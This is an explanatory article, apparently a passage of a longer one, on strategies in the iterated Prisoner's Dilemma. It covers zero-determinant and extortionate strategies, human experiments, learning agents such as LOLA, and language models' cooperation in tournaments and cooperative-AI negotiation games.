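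Knight and colleagues also added noise to their reconstruction of the second tournament. When 1% of moves went wrong, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Otto Borufsen's program, k42r, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat, although its methods for escaping alternating and mutual defection had given it no advantage over tit for tat in 1980. Forgiveness was not enough to win in this field, since the new winner cooperated on only 61% of its moves, against tit for tat's 70%.

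Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have planned for errors if the rules had included them. Some of the old programs still did well. In the field of 272 strategies, the best of them ranked 16th without noise, fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of the more elaborate entries were too complex for the cooperative, error-free tournament of 1980 but better suited to harder conditions. This is further evidence against Axelrod's advice not to be too clever.

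Generosity also stops helping when errors are too frequent. As the error rate approaches one half, the other player's moves become random regardless of the rule they follow, so the best reply is to defect every time.

### How one player can control the scores

Tit for tat, generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift are all memory-one strategies. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. The outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1).

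Researchers had studied such strategies for decades before Press and Dyson (2012) showed, in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, that some of them, which they called zero-determinant strategies, let one player dictate how the two scores are related.

Suppose X plays (*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄) and Y plays some other memory-one strategy. Together the two strategies fix the chance of moving from any outcome to any other, and so the long-run shares of moves that end in CC, CD, DC and DD. Call these shares *v*₁ to *v*₄, with X's move first. The average scores are:

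*s*X = 3*v*₁ + 0*v*₂ + 5*v*₃ + 1*v*₄

*s*Y = 3*v*₁ + 5*v*₂ + 0*v*₃ + 1*v*₄

Press and Dyson showed that any weighted sum of the four shares is proportional to a determinant, a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers. One column of the grid holds the weights. Another is (*p*₁ − 1, *p*₂ − 1, *p*₃, *p*₄), which X alone controls. A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. X can therefore choose a combination of the two players' payoffs, α(3, 0, 5, 1) + β(3, 5, 0, 1) + γ(1, 1, 1, 1), and set the four probabilities so that X's column equals it. When the same combination supplies the weights, two columns match and the determinant is zero. The weighted sum is then zero too, which means that

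α*s*X + β*s*Y + γ = 0

whatever Y does.

A simple count gives the same result. X cooperates on a share *v*₁ + *v*₂ of all moves. X's strategy implies that the share on the following moves is *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄. In a long game these two shares must be equal, so

(*p*₁ − 1)*v*₁ + (*p*₂ − 1)*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄ = 0.

If the four coefficients match a combination of the payoffs, this equation is already a relation between the scores.

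X cannot enforce every relation, because the probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. For example, X can hold Y's score at any level from 1 to 3 but cannot fix its own. The strategy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) holds every opponent to 2 points a move. Y cannot escape by using a longer memory, because Press and Dyson proved that for any longer-memory strategy, some memory-one strategy would produce the same scores against X.

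### Demanding three times the gain

An extortionate strategy secures a fixed multiple of the other player's gain over joint defection. To get three times Y's gain, X has to enforce *s*X − 1 = 3(*s*Y − 1). For each outcome, X takes X's own gain over 1 point, subtracts three times Y's gain, and divides by 26. X then adds the result to 1 if X has just cooperated, or to 0 if X has just defected:

| Last outcome (X first) | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain minus three times Y's | Divided by 26 | X's chance of cooperating |
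|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor of 13 or more would keep the probabilities in range and enforce the same relation.

If Y always cooperates, both players cooperate on 7/11 of the moves and X alone defects on the other 4/11. Y averages 21/11, or 1.91 points, and X averages 41/11, or 3.73. Joint defection would give each player 1 point, so Y gains 0.91 over that and X gains 2.73. If Y always defected, both players would fall to 1 point. Full cooperation is therefore Y's best response to this fixed strategy, even though X gains three points over joint defection for every point Y gains.

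Tit for tat is the fair case, in which X demands only an equal share. The differences in gains after the four outcomes are then 0, −5, 5 and 0. Dividing by 5 and adding 1 or 0 as before gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit for tat. The two players' long-run scores are therefore always equal.

Press and Dyson expected an extortioner to do well against any player who simply adjusts to earn more. They simulated players who faced a fivefold demand and changed their strategies in small steps that each raised their own scores. In every run these players ended up cooperating fully, which earned them 1.59 points a move and the extortioner 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. They also recognised that a player who expects the extortioner to respond might refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a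 division of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

### Extortion among many players

An extortioner never cooperates after joint defection, so two extortioners playing each other end up defecting forever, and each earns 1 point a move. As extortion spreads through a population, extortioners meet each other more often and their scores fall.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) showed that, for this reason, extortionate strategies are not evolutionarily stable. They found a similar weakness in strategies that fix the other player's score. One that held every opponent to 2 points earned about 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it won every direct contest. But it also held its own copies to 2 points, while win-stay, lose-shift players earned 3 from each other. Win-stay, lose-shift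 drove it to extinction from every starting mixture that they tried. A zero-determinant player that could recognise and cooperate with its own kind would do better, although Adami and Hintze expected opponents to evolve countermeasures.

The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin put an extortionate strategy that demanded a double share into a tournament of nineteen strategies. The strategy won more matches than any other except constant defection, but only constant defection had a lower total score. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2012), the mathematician Mike Shulman argued from this result that extortion beats tit for tat only if the aim is to outscore a single opponent rather than to collect points. Against tit for tat, extortion leads to mutual defection.

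Extortion may still help cooperation to evolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes simulations by Christian Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund in which extortionate strategies almost disappeared once a population exceeded ten players. But in other simulations with only a few strategies, extortionate ones undermined constant defection and made room for win-stay, lose-shift, which then predominated in populations of more than fifty. Tit for tat could make room for it in the same way.

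### Generous zero-determinant strategies

Stewart and Plotkin's winner was also a zero-determinant strategy, but it measured both scores against the 3 points each player earns when both cooperate. It enforced *s*X − 3 = 2(*s*Y − 3), so if Y fell half a point short of 3, X fell a whole point short. Y does best by always cooperating, which earns both players 3. Shulman worked out one strategy with this property. It plays tit for tat, except that after the other player defects, it still cooperates an eighth of the time if it had cooperated on that move, and a quarter of the time if both had defected.

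The winner's total was only about 1% higher than generous tit for tat's, which in turn was about 5% higher than tit for tat's. Knight and colleagues got a similar order when they added Stewart and Plotkin's entries to the second tournament, without noise:

| Strategy | Average points a move |
|---|---|
| Generous zero-determinant strategy | 2.834 |
| Borufsen's program (k42r) | 2.825 |
| Generous tit for tat | 2.819 |
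| Tit for tat | 2.812 |

First and fourth place were about 3 points apart in a game of 151 moves. The other zero-determinant strategies were spread throughout the ranking, so being able to enforce a relation between the two players' scores was not enough to do well.

In later simulations, Stewart and Plotkin found that evolution in large populations strongly favoured generous zero-determinant strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it also favoured a few strategies that were neither zero-determinant nor generous in this sense.

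### Do people give in to extortion?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what they were playing against. Some programs were generous and others were extortionate, with the harshest set to take the same threefold share as in the example above. Against every program, the students would have earned most by cooperating throughout.

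The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, but those students cooperated on only 34.2% of moves, compared with 67.7% against the generous programs, so the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated. Cooperating 10% less often against the harshest programs cost a student 1.1 cents a round, but it cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

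Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had too little time to learn and might have thought they were punishing a person. They repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew their opponent was a computer. When students knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with both. With only 60 rounds, the two programs scored about the same. When students did not know they were playing a computer, the generous program scored higher, even over 500 rounds.

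This fits Press and Dyson's distinction, since there is little point in holding out against a program that will never change its terms. Even in these favourable conditions, extortion averaged slightly less over the whole game than the 3 points a round available from steady cooperation. It passed that level only later, averaging 3.13 in the last 60 rounds.

Human extortioners have had mixed success. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved extortionately outscored their partners but earned less from the game than generous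 players did. Extortion paid only when the experimenters added a €10 bonus.

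## What have AI researchers taken from the tournaments?

AI researchers have used the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether programs trained by reinforcement learning come to cooperate. Such a program starts with more or less random behaviour and gradually adjusts it to earn more reward, whereas Axelrod's entrants wrote their strategies by hand. More recently, researchers have entered language models in tournaments like Axelrod's.

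### Why learning agents defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on the game with payoffs of −1 each for joint cooperation, −2 each for joint defection, 0 for defecting alone and −3 for cooperating alone. Each agent learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous move.

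When each agent simply raised its own expected score, both learned to defect and averaged −1.98 points a move. Early in training, each agent's moves hardly depend on the other's last move, so defection earns 1 point more than cooperation on every move and both agents drift towards it. DOWNING opened with two defections in the first tournament for much the same reason. Each agent also treats the other's strategy as fixed when adjusting its own, so it ignores how its play will affect what the other learns.

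The LOLA method, named after the paper's title, adds that missing effect. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two agents' probabilities, and V₁ for the first agent's expected total score. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the adjustment that the second agent is about to make to improve its own score. That adjustment depends on θ₁, so the first agent can influence it. Suppose the first agent becomes likelier to cooperate after cooperation and to defect after defection. Cooperating now pays the second agent better, its next adjustment makes it cooperate more, and the first agent gains.

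In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points, close to full cooperation. By the authors' measure they played tit for tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. A separate test mixed the two methods:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
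| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

An agent scores more with LOLA whichever of the two learning methods the other agent uses, and both agents score most when both use LOLA. Choosing between the methods is therefore not itself a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Tit for tat uses only the other player's last move, whereas the basic version of LOLA needs the other agent's exact strategy. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without this information in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately, which would make 50% of them their own colour. For LOLA agents the share was about 80%, but only about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's strategy from its behaviour.

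LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Each then tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other's attempt to do the same. *COLA* (Willi et al., 2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", notes that it can move agents away from stable outcomes, and proposes a method that removes the inconsistency. *LOQA* (2024) lists other fixes, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable method to guarantee that learning settles.

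In situations without moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect", an agent also has to learn which behaviour counts as cooperating. For this reason, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* that the original tit for tat does not apply to realistic situations. They trained one agent to imitate how cooperative another was being, and in a coin-collecting game it learned to respond much as tit for tat would.

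### Language models enter the tournament

Learning agents like these start with no information about the game, whereas language models are trained on text that discusses Axelrod's tournaments. Cooperation by language models is therefore weaker evidence that reciprocity emerges by itself.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran seven tournaments that produced 31,949 decisions by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Six of the tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models, 24 players in all. After each of the first four phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and strategies that had scored badly lost them. The payoffs were Axelrod's, and the players knew the chance that a game would end after each round. This makes it possible to compare tit for tat's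 results with the 2/3 threshold for its collective stability:

| Chance of ending | *w* | Above 2/3? | Copies of tit for tat, first phase to fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | Yes | 2 to 2 in all three runs |
| 25% | 0.75 | Yes | 2 to 3 in one run, 2 to 2 in the other |
| 75% | 0.25 | No | 2 to 0 |

At *w* = 0.25, a player who always defects earns 5.33 points from tit for tat, while tit for tat earns only 4 from a copy of itself. Tit for tat had disappeared by the third phase.

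The results fit the theory but are a weak test of it. The threshold applies to a population of only tit for tat players, and here they were one in twelve. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once, and their rule for adding and removing copies was coarse. A strategy with two copies gained a third only if it scored about 12% above average, and lost one only if it scored about 13% below. In one of the tournaments with a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase, and even RANDOM survived. Payne and Alloui-Cros took this as a sign of a stable ecosystem, but it may only mean that the differences in score were too small to change the number of copies.

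The models differed most when games were shortest. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2.2% of moves and held 16 of the 24 places at the end. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated on 95.7% of moves and had no places left by the third phase. When the chance was 10%, both models cooperated on more than 85% of moves.

The seventh tournament also included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. It started with four copies each of every model, RANDOM and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. Claude was the most forgiving model. After cooperating while the other player defected, it cooperated again 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini. Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

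Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning rather than repeating what they had read, because models trained on much the same literature played so differently. One of Gemini's rare decisions to cooperate in the 75% tournament complicates this argument. In its written explanation, Gemini recommended tit for tat by name and called it nice, retaliatory and forgiving, as Axelrod had. It had miscalculated the expected length of the game as four rounds instead of 1.33. Gemini apparently took the strategy from the literature, and the arithmetic mistake made it look suitable.

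Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, set language models against 240 classic strategies in games that either lasted an announced 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classic strategies and tended to be nice, retaliatory and generous. But much of their evidence is the number of games won and the difference between the two players' scores. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner, so a model can easily beat it on both measures and still collect fewer points overall.

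They also compared the models with ten people when an opponent changed strategy mid-game. The paper's introduction describes the models as slower to adapt than the people, but its table shows the models recovering in 3.7 rounds and the people in 5.4.

### Cooperation when the last round is known

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. The games included several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect". Each game lasted ten rounds, as the prompt stated, so uncertainty about when the game would end cannot explain any cooperation. By the unravelling argument, the models should have defected in every round.

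GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, cooperating less than 2.7% of the time in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may not have applied the unravelling argument.

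Reciprocity alone could also produce Claude's result. Tit for tat ignores how many rounds remain, so it cooperates in the last round if the other player cooperated in the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 played almost this way, cooperating 92.8% of the time after the other player cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection.

Affonso contrasts this with Gemini 3 Flash, at 83.6% and 0.3%, and calls Gemini a grudge-holder because it almost never cooperated right after a defection. Tit for tat never does either, but unlike a rule that holds a grudge, it cooperates again once the other player has returned to cooperation. These two percentages do not isolate that case.

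Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but those two models faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other as well as fixed strategies. Nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing.

Comparisons among the sixteen are fairer, and they show large changes between generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. A finding about one company's model may therefore not hold for its successor.

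A result for one model may not even hold for the same model with a different prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds in character, and varied how the prompt described the same character. GPT-5.2 cooperated on 98.2% of moves with a plain description and 23.0% with a more elaborate one. Cooperation shifted by as much as 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by at most 7.7 for DeepSeek's model. Changing how the prompt presented the game had a smaller effect, at most 19.3 points.

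For GPT-5.2, the same rewording changed cooperation by only 27.1 points on average against four fixed opponents, one of which was tit for tat. When two copies played each other, the new wording affected both, and each could respond to the other's changed behaviour. But two copies of DeepSeek's model were slightly less sensitive to the wording than one copy facing a fixed opponent.

Affonso gave every model the same instructions, as did Payne and Alloui-Cros, so their comparisons are fair only for those instructions. Singh and colleagues tried several prompts in a pilot study and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. Affonso had planned to test other framings but did not do so on a large scale.

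### The case for reciprocity between AI systems

AI companies increasingly offer models that act for people, for example by shopping or negotiating. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on how such systems, and the people they act for, could cooperate when their interests partly conflict.

AI researchers use tit for tat as an example of a strategy that considers how others will behave, and credit it with the same four properties as Axelrod did. They also describe it as a norm that sustains itself in a repeated game once players expect each other to follow it. This makes reciprocity attractive where no authority can enforce agreements. In file-sharing networks, for instance, users may refuse to share with people who do not share themselves, and developers can later build that rule into the software by slowing those people's service.

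The LOLA experiments add to this case because they show that self-interested agents can arrive at reciprocity without a programmer writing it in. A population still has to move to a cooperative arrangement, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that this usually takes more understanding than maintaining one, since the players have not yet seen it work.

Their account is too favourable to tit for tat in two places. They credit its forgiveness with helping players recover from mistakes, but tit for tat copes badly with noise. They also list it among the subgame-perfect equilibria of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, each player's rule must be the best reply after every possible history, and tit for tat is not the best reply after an accidental defection. Designers who want a reciprocating system that can cope with errors would do better to start from a forgiving or contrite version.

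### Agreeing on what counts as defection

The rules of Axelrod's tournaments defined which move was a defection. But in a negotiation, each side may make an offer it considers fair and see the other's offer as an attempt to take too much.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem. Several of them worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems. They imagine two companies that train negotiating agents separately and have not agreed on a standard of fairness. One of their games has these payoffs:

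| | Second agent chooses B | Second agent chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Plan B gives one agent 4 points and the other 1, while Plan S gives each agent 2. Plan B has the larger total, 5 points instead of 4, but Plan S is more equal and better for the worse-off agent. A third standard is the product of the two payoffs, which is 4 for either plan. Tossing a coin between the plans is better by this standard, because the average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, and their product is 4.5. An impartial person could defend any of these standards.

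Suppose the first agent aims for the largest total payoff and the second for equal payoffs. Each follows its own standard and punishes any departure from it by minimizing the highest payoff the other can get. In the first round they choose B and S, and both get nothing. Each has done what it considers fair but sees the other's choice as a defection.

The first agent now punishes the second by choosing B, which limits the second to at most 1 point instead of 2. The second punishes the first by choosing S, which limits the first to at most 2 points instead of 4. These are the same choices they made before, so both get nothing again. After ten rounds each has 0 points. If both had followed plan B, the first would have 40 points and the second 10, and if both had followed plan S, each would have 20.

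Copying the other's last move does not help either. The agents would swap plans after every round and never choose the same one.

Stastny and colleagues proved that punishing rules of this kind can lock two agents into such a conflict. In their experiments with this game, the agents failed to coordinate but did not treat the mismatch as defection. LOLA agents that had trained together settled on one plan or the other, but agents from different training runs often failed to settle on the same one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs had cooperated easily, because that game has only one obvious way to cooperate.

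Punishment did appear in a more complicated coin-collecting game. The two agents had to cooperate to pick up some coins, which gave the largest total but benefited one agent more. They could also collect other coins alone. An agent that aimed for equality would expect the worse-off agent to take some of these without being punished, while an agent that aimed for the largest total could treat this as defection.

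The researchers used a version of tit for tat for complex games, based on work by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. It learns a cooperative way of playing and a punishing one, and switches to punishing when it detects a defection. Each agent aimed for either the largest total or equality, and pairs were scored from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best result by either standard. Pairs scored 0.82 when both aimed for the largest total, 0.95 when both aimed for equality, and 0.12 when there was one agent of each kind. Swapping which player followed which standard raised the mixed pair's score to 0.92, probably because the player who stood to gain from equality was no longer the one insisting on it.

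Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept more than one standard. Before punishing, such an agent checks whether the other is following another standard on its list and, if so, picks again from the list at random. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making the equality-seeking agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the other one flexible raised it to 0.91.

A flexible agent can be exploited, much like an overly generous one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Because it accepts either standard, it ends up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on, so a company could gain by training its agent to accept only the standard that suits the company. If both companies do this, their agents will again insist on different standards. The method also requires each agent to know the other's payoffs, and in a real negotiation both sides may have reason to misstate them.
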